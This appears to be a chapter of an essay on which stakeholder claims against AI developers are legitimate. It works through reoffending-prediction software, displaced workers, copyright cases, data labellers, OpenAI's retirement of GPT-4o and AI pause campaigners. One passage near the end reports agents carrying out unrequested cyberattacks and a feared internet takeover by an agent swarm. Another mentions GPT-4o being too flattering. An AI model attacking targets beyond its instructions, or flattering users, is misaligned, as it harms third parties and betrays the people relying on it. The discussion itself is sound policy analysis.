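A team that accepts that it needs legitimacy also needs a way to test for it. In *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work*, Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues try out several definitions of "stakeholder" on software that judges use in sentencing to predict whether a convicted defendant will reoffend.

Ajmani and colleagues begin with value-sensitive design, a method in which designers study people's values early in a project. It defines a stakeholder as anyone who interacts with the system or is affected by it, and says designers should value the perspectives of all stakeholders and nobody else. For software that predicts reoffending, the stakeholders include judges, but also the owner of a for-profit prison, who will make more money if the software overestimates the risk and judges send more people to prison. Ajmani and colleagues think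 it would be absurd to value the owner's perspective in the design.

The definition from value-sensitive design can also exclude a properly elected legislator. Ajmani and colleagues imagine one whom the people of Earth elected but who lives on a planet several light-years away. Nothing on Earth can affect this legislator, and it does not care what happens here, though it can hear policy questions and answer them. Under the definition it is not a stakeholder, so the designers have no reason to consult it. Ajmani and colleagues made the legislator so remote to rule out the objection that real legislators are affected through their voters.

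They then try a definition based on Phillips's earlier work, in which a party is a legitimate stakeholder if and only if the system has a moral or contractual obligation to it. The argument about the prison owner runs like this:

1. A party is a legitimate stakeholder if and only if the system has a moral or contractual obligation to it.
2. Designers should value a party's perspective if and only if it is a legitimate stakeholder.
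3. The system has no such obligation to the prison owner.
4. So designers should not value his perspective.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it depends on premise 3, which Ajmani and colleagues simply label "given" in the formal version. In the surrounding prose, they add that the owner is not a paying client and that the system owes him only what it owes everyone, such as respect for basic rights. Someone who thinks the owner deserves a say would reject premise 3 and can still accept the rest.

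The argument that the legislator is a legitimate stakeholder has a gap. It needs a premise that the system has an obligation to the legislator, but the premise given is that people elected the legislator to make policy. A further premise could connect the two, for instance that companies ought to listen to lawmakers with authority over their products. That is plausible, but Ajmani and colleagues do not state it, and their own standard of validity requires premises that guarantee the conclusion.

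The gap matters because "legitimate" has two meanings here. The legislator has legitimate authority, which is a right to decide, while the schoolgirl has a legitimate complaint, which is a reason for the company to help her. A regulator can have authority over a release without being harmed by it, and the girl's complaint can be excellent even though she has no right to decide company policy. The 1997 model gives each of them one point for legitimacy despite this difference.

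For the third case, a previously convicted defendant from a racial minority, Ajmani and colleagues return to the definition from value-sensitive design. The defendant is a stakeholder because the software affects their sentence. The prison owner is also a stakeholder, and the two have conflicting interests. To rank them, Ajmani and colleagues use critical race theory, the study of how institutions sustain racial inequality. In the version they use, designers must put marginalised people's perspectives first, so the defendant comes before the owner.

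The defendant's priority comes entirely from the added theory. Ajmani and colleagues acknowledge this and rightly count it as an advantage, since readers can see which moral view the designers have adopted and argue with it. But the theory covers only part of what seems wrong. A defendant from the racial majority whom the software wrongly rates as dangerous could also spend extra years in prison, and would have a strong claim to a fair assessment without belonging to any marginalised group.

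### Does "the system has an obligation to this party" answer the question?

Suppose the prison owner buys the software. His contract makes him a legitimate stakeholder under the definition, so by premise 2 the designers should value his perspective. Yet the seller owes him only what he paid for, perhaps working software and customer support, and not a say in how long other people stay in prison. An obligation is always an obligation to do something in particular, and the definition doesn't specify what.

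It also leaves out who has the obligation, which can't be the software. The court that uses the prediction may owe the defendant a chance to challenge it, and the company that built the software may owe the court an honest account of the software's error rate.

A more useful statement has the form "*A* owes *B* *X* because of *Z*", where *Z* is something other than *B*'s legitimacy. If *Z* is a contract, anyone can read it. If *Z* is a benefit to the company, as in Phillips's account, people can check whether the company accepted it. But if the team can say only that it has a moral obligation to take *B* seriously, it has restated its verdict that *B* counts. Ajmani and colleagues claim that their method exposes hidden assumptions, not that it guarantees sound moral conclusions. It exposes them well in the case of the prison owner, because it puts the assumption that needs defending on a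 line of its own.

Filling in *Z* gives a better argument against the owner than "given" does. He would have to say that judges should impose longer sentences because his income would rise, and his income has no bearing on what a defendant deserves or how dangerous the defendant is. Filling in *Z* is also better than excluding all financial interests, which would rule out a defendant's worry about losing his wages. The designers could still use what the owner knows. If he has reliable figures on how many former inmates return, those are evidence about reoffending, whoever supplies them.

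For the image generator, a release team might write that the developer owes the people in the photographs a working filter, because the developer would otherwise supply the means to humiliate them without their consent, and it can prevent much of the harm at modest cost. Someone who disagrees could dispute several parts of this claim. An engineer might doubt that the filter would work, a finance director might question the cost, and a lawyer might argue that the blame lies with the people who make the pictures, not with the company whose tool they use. Testing could settle the engineer's doubt, and a budget could settle the finance director's. The lawyer's objection is moral, so the team will have to answer it with reasons, for instance that a company can share responsibility for a misuse it foresaw and could have prevented.

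Naming *A* helps with another problem in AI supply chains, where Hopkins and colleagues warn that each company can blame another, so that a person with a good claim goes from one support desk to the next. Several companies can owe the same woman different things. The developer may owe her a filter, and the app maker that built on its model may owe her a ban on the man who made the picture. The website that hosts the picture owes her its removal, even if the developer and the app maker have done everything they should.

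## Workers and creators: when a loss may not be a wrong

An illustrator who loses half her commissions to an image generator can show how much she has lost. To have a claim on the developer, she also needs a reason why the developer owes her something, and the loss alone may not be enough. When a new bakery takes business from an older one across the street, hardly anyone thinks the new bakery should pay compensation.

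### Mill on disappointed competitors

Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gives what is still the standard case against such claims. People who pursue a legitimate aim often cause loss to others, or take something that others "had a reasonable hope of obtaining". His examples are success in an overcrowded profession and in a competitive examination. The winner gains from the losers' wasted effort, but Mill thought it better for mankind in general that this should not deter people from competing. He concluded that disappointed competitors have no legal or moral right to protection from this kind of suffering, and that society should interfere only when the winner uses fraud, treachery or force.

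Applied to a translator who loses work to a language model, the argument is:

1. Losing to a competitor who uses fair means gives a person no claim on that competitor.
2. The developer competed with the translator by fair means.
3. So she has no claim on the developer for her lost work.

Premise 1 rests on the general interest, not on anyone's right to get rich. Mill calls trade "a social act" that society may in principle regulate, and he defends free trade because it works better than the alternatives. If some form of competition left people worse off overall, his argument would no longer justify it.

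One reply is that AI may displace people too fast. Imagine a trade of 10,000 translators in which 300 retire each year. If the trade loses 5,000 jobs over 20 years, retirements can cover the loss, though fewer young people will enter the trade. If it loses the same number in two years, only 600 translators retire and 4,400 have to find other work, many of them at the same time and with the same skills.

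Mill had considered this problem for workers displaced by machines in his *Principles of Political Economy* (1848). He wrote that nothing could be "a more legitimate object of the legislator's care" than people sacrificed to the gains of others. He thought legislators should slow the spread of machinery if it ever became fast enough to seriously reduce the money available for employing people. So although Mill denied that the losers had a claim on the winner, he thought they had one on the government.

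Another reply is that the gains may not reach the people who lose. Economists often use the Kaldor-Hicks test, which counts a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. A translation model that brings its customers and investors $100 million and costs translators $60 million passes this test even if the translators receive no compensation. A translator might accept open competition as a general rule because she also benefits from cheaper food, medicine and software. That reason is weaker if most of the gains go to a few shareholders and nobody compensates her.

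Neither reply shows that the developer cheated. A third might, if the developer trained its model on the translator's own work, but whether it does depends on what the developer copied and how.

### What the employment figures show

The point about speed would be pressing if AI were already putting large numbers of people out of work. The evidence on this is mixed, and most of it concerns young people that firms have not hired.

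Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, the firms had between 3.5 and 5 million employees each month. The researchers sorted occupations into fifths by how much of the work a language model could do. From ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 to June 2026, total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by about 4%.

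Workers aged 22 to 25 did worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed jobs had kept pace, they would have stood at 110% of their starting level instead of 89%, so the shortfall is

1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 19%.

The same measure gave 15% in July 2025. Firms had hired fewer young people into exposed jobs but had not lost more of those they already employed. The falls were concentrated in jobs where people mainly use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them do it.

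Young workers' employment fell by 18 percentage points more in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues are careful not to claim that AI caused the gap. Controlling for the share of people in each occupation who have degrees reduces it to 9 points. Adding controls for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8, which is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Education might be a rival explanation, but it might also be how AI has its effect, since language models are good at the kind of knowledge students get from textbooks.

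The timing is also disputed. Iscenko and Millet (2026) found that vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT. They argue that employment fell later because firms had already stopped replacing people who left. Fortune (2026) reported that economists at Google, which sells AI models, blamed interest rates for the decline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and that controlling for interest rates alone leaves it at 18 points. This is a good reply to the interest-rate explanation, but it does not remove the doubt about education.

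French data show a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (Banque de France, October 2026), combines official records of hiring and departures with a survey of firms' use of AI. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% in the most exposed occupations between November 2022 and March 2026, and by 7.5% in the least exposed. That came to about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year in the exposed occupations, which include translators, interpreters and journalists.

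The 75,000 figure does not measure lost jobs, because fewer young people also left permanent contracts. Departures fell 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed. When fewer people leave, firms have fewer posts to fill. Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that used AI intensively and other firms.

Canada does not fit this pattern. Statistics Canada analysed labour force surveys from January 2006 to August 2026 and found "no broad evidence" that AI had led to substantially less hiring or more departures, according to CityNews Toronto's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Among people aged 15 to 29, hiring rates fell more in jobs with low exposure to AI than in more exposed jobs.

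| Study | What it measured | Jobs more exposed to AI | Jobs less exposed to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US payrolls, Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Employment, ages 22–25 | Down 11% | Up 10% |
| French records, Bergeaud and colleagues | Permanent hires, ages 21–29 | Down 28% | Down 7.5% |
| Canadian surveys, CityNews Toronto | Hiring rate, ages 15–29 | From 3.2% to 3.0% | From 4.0% to 3.3% |

The three studies may disagree partly because they classify jobs differently and the Canadian age band includes teenagers. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the Canadian study, also pointed to US tariffs, changes in immigration and the after-effects of the pandemic. Hiring in jobs that involve a lot of coding fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, so firms may have hired too many people then. The Bank of Canada found no broad change in the labour market either, though it thought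 getting into the most exposed occupations might be harder than in 2019.

Call centres are a more specific test because chatbots already answer customers' questions. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, from October 2026, put worldwide headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight showed a fall from a year earlier. Yet The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reported that outsourcing was still growing in the Philippines, where it employed about 1.9 million people in 2025. Both can be true if richer countries are losing the jobs and some of the work is moving offshore. An economist quoted in Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore workers* goes further, saying that AI is fuelling the offshore industry's growth.

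### Who owes a displaced worker anything

If AI does explain much of the American and French pattern, the typical loser is a 23-year-old who applied for 60 jobs and got none. Mill's phrase about a good that someone had a reasonable hope of obtaining describes her loss almost exactly. She has no former employer to ask for redundancy pay, and she can't tell whether AI, interest rates or a better candidate cost her the job.

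An employer owes duties mainly to the people it already employs. A firm that replaces its translators with a language model has chosen to do so, knows who they are, and has benefited from their work, perhaps for decades. It can give them notice, retraining or severance pay. It is much harder to say what the firm owes a stranger it would have hired if AI did not exist.

The state can pay for an unemployed worker's training and income support without first proving why she is out of work, and it can fund this by taxing those who gain from AI. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) says that existing studies cannot determine AI's total effect on jobs, but still expects that public authorities will have to support affected workers through the transition. Those authorities have some time to prepare. In an early 2026 survey of about 7,000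 French firms, reported by Genre and Parpais, two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees were using generative AI, and firms expected it to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

The developer's duty is narrower. Fraud is one of Mill's exceptions, so if a developer tells employers that its model can replace their translators when its own tests show otherwise, the translators who lose their jobs have a legitimate complaint. The developer also has data that nobody else has on how people use its model. Anthropic publishes figures on the tasks people give its model Claude, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues used them to separate jobs where AI replaces people's work from jobs where it helps. Withholding such figures would make it harder for governments to help the right people, with very little benefit to anyone.

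Delaying a release is usually a poor remedy. If two rivals already sell equally good translation models, a developer doesn't help translators by holding its own back for six months. A delay could help if the developer were well ahead of everyone else and somebody used the time, for example to set up a retraining scheme. A displaced worker therefore has a legitimate claim against the developer only if it used improper means, broke a promise, or failed to take an easy step that would have reduced the harm. That step will more often be advance warning or better information than a restriction on the model.

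### Copying and competition

If a developer trained the model on a translator's work, she can also object that the developer used that work to compete with her. This objection combines two claims, one about copying without consent and one about competition, and either can arise without the other.

Suppose one developer licenses every picture it trains on from a stock library, at a price the artists in the library accepted. An illustrator who never sold anything to the library loses half her commissions to the resulting image generator. She can complain only about competition. Another developer copies a widow's unpublished letters from a private website into its training data. She loses no money because of the model, so she can complain only about the copying.

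In the US case *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a court separated losses from wrongs. Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, and had also bought and scanned millions of printed books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training the models and scanning the purchased books were both fair use, which in US law permits some copying without the owner's permission. He ruled that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not fair use, and ordered a trial on that part of the claim.

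Alsup treated competition much as Mill had. The authors feared that Claude would help people produce large numbers of rival books. He compared their objection to complaining that schools teach children to write well, and said copyright law does not protect authors from that kind of competition.

Anthropic settled before the trial, agreeing in September 2025 to pay at least $1.5 billion for about 482,000 books, roughly $3,000 each, and to destroy the pirated files. The settlement did not require it to withdraw any model. Many authors were left out, partly because a book qualified only if it had been registered with the US Copyright Office in time. Two novelists whose books Anthropic had downloaded could therefore have equally good moral claims, but only the one whose book was registered in time would qualify for payment.

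Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same federal district disagreed with him about competition in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Chhabria ruled for Meta against 13 authors, but mainly because they had produced too little evidence. He thought that training could well be unlawful if the model flooded the market with works that compete with the originals. He rejected Alsup's comparison with teaching schoolchildren to write, which does not produce competing works at the same scale or speed.

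Courts in Europe have disagreed about whether a trained model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025 the High Court in London mostly rejected Getty Images' claims against Stability AI over its image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain, and the judge held that the model's weights were not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. A week later a Munich court ruled against OpenAI because its models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs, which the court treated as a reproduction. These are all lower-court decisions, which higher courts can overturn. The disagreement matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights, because on the Munich court's reasoning it might be distributing copies of the songs.

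### How much does the copying explain?

Suppose the new bakery stole its first month's flour from the old one. It owes the old bakery for the flour, but not obviously for all the customers who prefer the new bread, since they might have switched anyway. Similarly, $3,000 may be a fair price for copying a novel, but it does not make up the loss for a novelist whose income has fallen by $20,000 a year.

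The novelist could reply that the competing model would not exist without the pirated books. Whether she is right depends on what the developer would have done if it had been required to get its material properly. Anthropic bought and scanned millions of books, which suggests that it could have built a competing model without piracy. In that case, the piracy was wrong but did not cause most of her loss. But if the only proper way to get illustrations had been to ask, and nearly every illustrator would have refused, the competition does depend on the wrong, and the developer owes more than a licence fee.

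That leaves open whether training without permission is wrong even when the developer paid for a copy. Those who think it's acceptable can argue that every illustrator learned by studying other people's pictures, and that nobody owns a style. Critics can reply that a student doesn't store a copy of every picture on the internet, and that artists who put their work online expected human viewers and didn't consent to training. The comparison with a student is weaker for the whole collection than for a single picture, because no student could take work from every illustrator at once.

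Phillips's principle of fairness, under which a company owes something to people whose cooperation it accepts, also gives the illustrators some support. They did not agree to cooperate, but it would be strange if the company owed less to people whose work it took without asking than to people it had asked.

A licence can respect an illustrator's right to be asked without coming anywhere near replacing her living. Suppose a developer trains on 2 billion pictures, 300 of them hers. Removing those 300 would make no visible difference to the generator, but removing every illustrator's pictures would leave it unable to draw. Each illustrator has little to bargain with alone, which is a good argument for letting them negotiate as a group. Even so, a fund of $100 million shared equally among the pictures would pay 5 cents for each, or $15 to her.

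A creator's claim about copying is legitimate if the developer obtained the work improperly, or if the creator had a moral right to decide on this use and the developer ignored that right. Before training, the developer can meet the claim by licensing the work or leaving it out. After training, the developer can pay the creator, retrain the model without the work, or withhold the model until the work is licensed.

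The competition claim holds only if the copying made the competition possible or one of the replies to Mill succeeds. The only release restriction that would fully answer it is not offering the generator at all. A filter that refuses requests for pictures in the style of a named living illustrator answers a smaller claim, because it stops customers from using her name to order a substitute for her. The generator can still compete with her in every other way.

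### Data workers and the chain of contracts

Some people lose out while working on the AI system itself. Data workers write, label and rate the examples used to train models, often as employees of a contractor or subcontractor.

In September 2025 *Wired* reported that more than 200 people who evaluated and improved Google's AI products had lost their jobs without warning in August, during a dispute over pay and conditions. They worked through GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company. Raters whom GlobalLogic employed directly earned $28 to $32 an hour, while those hired through other contractors earned $18 to $22 for the same work, a difference of about $20,000 over a full-time year. Two workers complained to the US labour board that the company had dismissed them unfairly, one of them after raising the subject of pay. Internal documents suggested that GlobalLogic was using the raters' work to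 train a system to rate automatically.

Google replied that GlobalLogic or its subcontractors employed the raters and were responsible for their working conditions, and that Google audits its suppliers against a code of conduct. This reply has some merit. Buying from a supplier does not in itself make a company responsible for providing sick pay to the supplier's staff, and GlobalLogic knew the raters and decided whom to dismiss.

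But the raters were not parties to Google's contract with GlobalLogic, and two companies cannot agree to cancel what one of them owes to a third person. They can agree on who carries out a duty. GlobalLogic can run the payroll, but Google would still be partly responsible if its contract terms made it impossible to treat the raters decently.

We can check whether a developer helped to cause harm to data workers by comparing what it paid the contractor with what decent conditions cost. Suppose a developer pays a contractor $12 for each hour of labelling violent images. If a fair wage costs $7, counselling $2 and overheads $5, no contractor can do the job properly for less than $14, and the developer has helped to cause any harm that results. If the developer pays $20 and the contractor still offers no counselling, the contractor is mainly to blame, though the developer should use its leverage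 as a customer to press for it.

*Time* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had agreed to pay the outsourcing company Sama $12.50 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, and that the Kenyan workers who did the labelling took home less than $2 an hour. Sama said the fee also had to cover its other costs. An outsider cannot tell from these figures how much was left over for better wages, but OpenAI could have asked Sama before signing the contract.

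Kenyan courts have at least refused to treat the contract as settling the matter. Sama also supplied content moderators to Facebook's owner, Meta. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal allowed moderators who had lost their jobs to sue Meta in Kenya, although Meta had argued that it had no presence there and did not employ them. The court decided only that the case could be heard in Kenya, not whether Meta had wronged anyone.

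Losing a rating job because a project ends or an automatic rater takes over is no more a wrong than losing any other contract. A data worker has a legitimate claim on the developer only if the harm comes from something the developer set, such as the price, deadline, material or secrecy rules, or from something it could have got the contractor to change. A worker who lost her job for asking about pay has a good complaint against the contractor, and also against the developer if it knew and kept sending work.

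Most of the remedies belong in the contract: a minimum wage that applies at every layer, limits on hours spent with violent material, counselling that continues after the job ends, and a way to complain to the developer without going through the boss. The release decision affects these workers mainly through its date. If the developer brings the image generator's launch forward by a month, workers have to label the same violent and sexual pictures in less time, and may spend ten-hour days on them. The women in the photographs need that filter, but they gain nothing from having it built this way. Delaying the launch would help both groups, though customers and investors would have to wait.

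## Users and campaigners: when the claimant's judgement or standing is doubted

Hardly anyone doubts that an illustrator who has lost half her commissions is worse off, or that she may complain on her own behalf. Managers more readily doubt the claims of a man who grieves because a company has retired his favourite chatbot, or of a woman outside the office who says she speaks for people born in 2100. They may think that the man misjudges his own interests and that nobody asked the woman to speak.

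### OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o

According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), OpenAI launched the language model GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, the company replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users. In the GPT-5 launch demonstration, OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy. Users began protesting within hours under the hashtag #keep4o, and a student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, the company brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers.

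OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move their work to another model, and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models let users adjust their tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That is still 100,000 people in every 100 million. If OpenAI was counting all its users, the share was higher among the subscribers who could choose the model. For example, if one user in 20 paid for ChatGPT, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers.

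The company did not immediately change the API, through which programmers reach its models. But Wu notes that four days after the retirement, it removed the API version that matched the one in ChatGPT. Users who could program were left with a version from November 2024, which might not behave like the one they were used to.

The salience model fits the August 2025 reversal well. Subscribers could cancel, and thousands of people complaining together could embarrass the company. Free users may have been just as attached to GPT-4o, but they did not get it back.

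### Does attachment give users a claim to continuity?

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. One user wrote of a companion named Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

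An argument for these users could run as follows:

1. A company that encourages people to rely on its product should take reasonable care not to hurt them when it withdraws the product.
2. OpenAI encouraged people to rely on GPT-4o.
3. Abrupt withdrawal hurt some of them, and they could not get the same model from anyone else.
4. So OpenAI owed them reasonable care in how it withdrew the model.

OpenAI could dispute premise 2. In April 2025 it reversed an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering, so it evidently did not want every kind of attachment. But by the end of August it knew how strongly some people relied on the model and had brought it back partly for that reason. Premise 2 is therefore more convincing for the February 2026 retirement than for the one in August 2025.

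The conclusion requires care, but it doesn't require keeping a model available permanently. A therapist who retires owes her patients notice and perhaps a referral, but she does not have to keep treating them for the rest of their lives. Lai suggests archives, optional access to old models, and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new one. Two weeks' notice at least gave people time to say goodbye, and one user in the study regretted not having had that time.

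A right to keep GPT-4o for life would need a stronger premise, because somebody has to pay for the computers that run it. OpenAI could avoid that cost by publishing the weights, but the company could then never withdraw the model from anyone, including people the model was harming.

### Is attachment itself the harm?

OpenAI listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. On this view, a user's wish to keep GPT-4o may be a symptom of that reliance. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's feelings can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. It suggests that we can understand #keep4o as grief caused by attachment, "not a rational assessment of capability loss".

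People who are grieving can still be right about what they have lost. Some users also complained about the new version's capability. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes one who found that it struggled with reasoning and sometimes contradicted itself.

More seriously, if protest counts as a sign of unhealthy dependence, nothing users say in defence of a model can count in its favour. To show that their attachment is harmful, a developer needs evidence other than the protest. It could check whether heavy users see less of their friends or abandon medical treatment, and ask what they think of the model after six months without it. One user in Lai's study wrote that GPT-4o "saved me from anxiety and depression". A developer cannot verify that from a post, but it has no better grounds for assuming the opposite. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about one in ten US adults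 use chatbots for emotional support, so this is not a fringe use.

The developer is also a poor judge of whether users' reliance on a model is unhealthy. Old models cost money to run, so a diagnosis of unhealthy reliance lets the company present a retirement that saves it money as an act of kindness. But attached subscribers keep paying, which also gives the company a motive to overlook real harm. Clinicians with access to the data and no stake in the answer would be more believable.

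Even a harmful attachment may be better ended gradually, just as doctors taper some addictive drugs because stopping at once is dangerous. Both arguments therefore support long notice and a gradual change, but they differ over what should happen afterwards. If the attachment does people good, the developer has a reason to keep the old model available or build a close replacement. If it does them harm, the developer should retire the model, help people find other support, and design the next one to encourage less reliance.

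OpenAI attributed the February retirement to low use and the improvements in its newer models, not to harm. A company that does withdraw a model for its users' own good should tell them that this is the reason, so that they can dispute it.

A company could also restrict only the uses of an old model that it worries about. In September 2025 OpenAI said that ChatGPT might switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. This leaves the old model available for everything else, but it also overrules the user's choice, and many users seem to resent being overruled, apart from any loss of the model itself. In Lai's data, 52% of the posts with the most coercive language, such as "forced" or "imposed", also made demands about rights, compared with about 15% of the others. Only 31 posts were in the coercive group, so the size of the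 gap is very uncertain.

Doubts about users' emotional attachment to a model don't weaken the claims of users who relied on it for work. One user, who had made GPT-4o a partner in a creative business, called its removal without notice "a huge blow". A company that dismissed the whole protest as emotional reliance would also be ignoring the ordinary duty a supplier has to its customers.

### What users agree to when they accept the terms

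A company could answer all these users by pointing out that they accepted its terms of service, which usually allow it to change or end a product. This argument has some force, because a subscriber who pays by the month can't say that OpenAI promised her permanent access to GPT-4o.

People can accept only the risks they know about. Someone who signed up to ChatGPT in 2023 could not have known that she would come to depend on a model that did not yet exist. She also had no chance to negotiate, and leaving became harder as she built her work and habits around the service. Even if she agreed that the company may end a product, she did not agree to every way of ending it, just as a tenant who accepts that the landlord may end the lease has not agreed to be locked out without notice.

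A user can't give up anyone else's claim either. If a man uploads a photograph of his former partner and ticks a box saying he has her permission, that doesn't weaken her claim.

The argument fails almost completely for children. Many legal systems let minors cancel most contracts, because children are bad at judging what they are giving up. A child can also get past an age check by typing a false year of birth. OpenAI has introduced software in most markets that predicts whether a user is under 18, which suggests that it does not rely on the age people give. It would be strange for a company to disbelieve the age a 14-year-old gave when he signed up, but hold him to the terms he accepted then.

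A parent's permission doesn't solve this, because it doesn't cover defects in the product. A mother who buys her son a ticket for a funfair ride hasn't agreed to a loose bolt. If a chatbot encourages a boy to harm himself, as families and states have alleged in court, neither his acceptance of the terms nor his mother's weakens his claim. His wishes are still evidence about what is good for him, and a teenager who has confided in a chatbot every night for a year may need more notice of changes to it than an adult would.

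### The lone picketer and the hunger striker

Mitchell and colleagues expected managers to ignore their lone picketer, whose sign blames a chemical company for the coming end of the world. The example relies on readers finding the sign absurd. It would be less convincing if the company's chief executive had published a letter saying its plant might end the world.

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. On 1 September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. The San Francisco Standard reported in *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025) that he took vitamins and electrolytes but no calories. Futurism later reported that he continued for 30 days, while Anthropic went on building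 its models.

A man's month-long fast shows that he is sincere and, in the 1997 model, makes his claim urgent, but it is not evidence that he is right.

Anthropic's managers could not consistently dismiss Reichstadter for saying that AI might cause a catastrophe, because their own chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed a statement to that effect. They could still reject his demand that they stop. Amodei made a similar distinction in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), which described grave risks from AI but criticised "doomerism", by which he partly meant thinking about those risks in "a quasi-religious way". He complained that some of the least sensible voices had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, and had called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. This complaint resembles the 1997 paper's picture of the picketer, although Amodei shares much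 of the worry.

By September, Amodei was asking for a slowdown himself. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up AI research that summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He still thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones available then.

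If Amodei is right, the campaigners' demand was a poor one in 2023 and became a better one when the facts changed. A campaigner could reply that countries need years to negotiate a pause and work out how to verify it, so the work should have started in 2023 even if the pause came later. I find no good answer to this in his argument about weak models, which covers what researchers would have done with the time but not how long the diplomacy would take.

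Rival company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's essay on the day he published it, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Berkowitz suggested this might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he said, the essay was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the firms they are supposed to control. Managers can accept a claim for self-interested reasons, so their agreement is not much better evidence than their earlier refusal.

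Amodei's proposal also falls short of what many campaigners want, because he says pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. Stop The AI Race, a campaign group, asks the head of every leading company to pledge publicly to pause if all the others do. This condition answers the usual objection that a company that stops alone hands the lead to its rivals. The writer Robin Sloan joined the group's march in July 2026 because the demand was so specific, and would have stayed away from a march against AI in general (Sloan 2026, *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*).

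But if every company pledges to pause once all the others have paused, they can all keep the pledge either by pausing together or by carrying on. Somebody therefore has to set a date and check that everyone has stopped. Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, so much of the remaining disagreement is about whether anyone could verify a worldwide pause.

### How a claim gains recognition

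As long as managers and the public regard the hunger striker's claim as baseless, he scores *p* + *l* + *u* = 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 and is a demanding stakeholder. If they come to accept the claim, then even though his protest hasn't changed, he scores 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 and becomes a dependent stakeholder.

Experts can supply evidence that a risk is real, though they have no special authority on how much risk other people should bear. *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* (Katsuyama, 2026) reports that AI researchers were among the protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November 2026, the day its shares began trading. Legislators can give a claim both power and legitimacy, which would make it definitive. In September some members of Congress were pressing for action, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. But ABC News' *Tech CEOs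 call for AI regulation* (2026) described political inaction in Washington, and President Trump opposed a slowdown because he feared that China would gain an advantage. The campaigners had sympathisers in government, but not yet a guardian who would give the companies an order.

Public opinion is the easiest kind of recognition to measure. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a poll of 2,140 US adults by the research centre AP-NORC in late September 2026. In the poll, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans) and 8% thought too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

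These figures make it hard to dismiss people who worry about AI as cranks. They don't show that 64% of Americans agree with Reichstadter, because people can think AI is moving too fast for many reasons. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, spoke to a truck driver in Minnesota whose main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. People can also want rules without expecting disaster. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 43% of those who expected AI's impact to be "very positive" still said the government had done too little.

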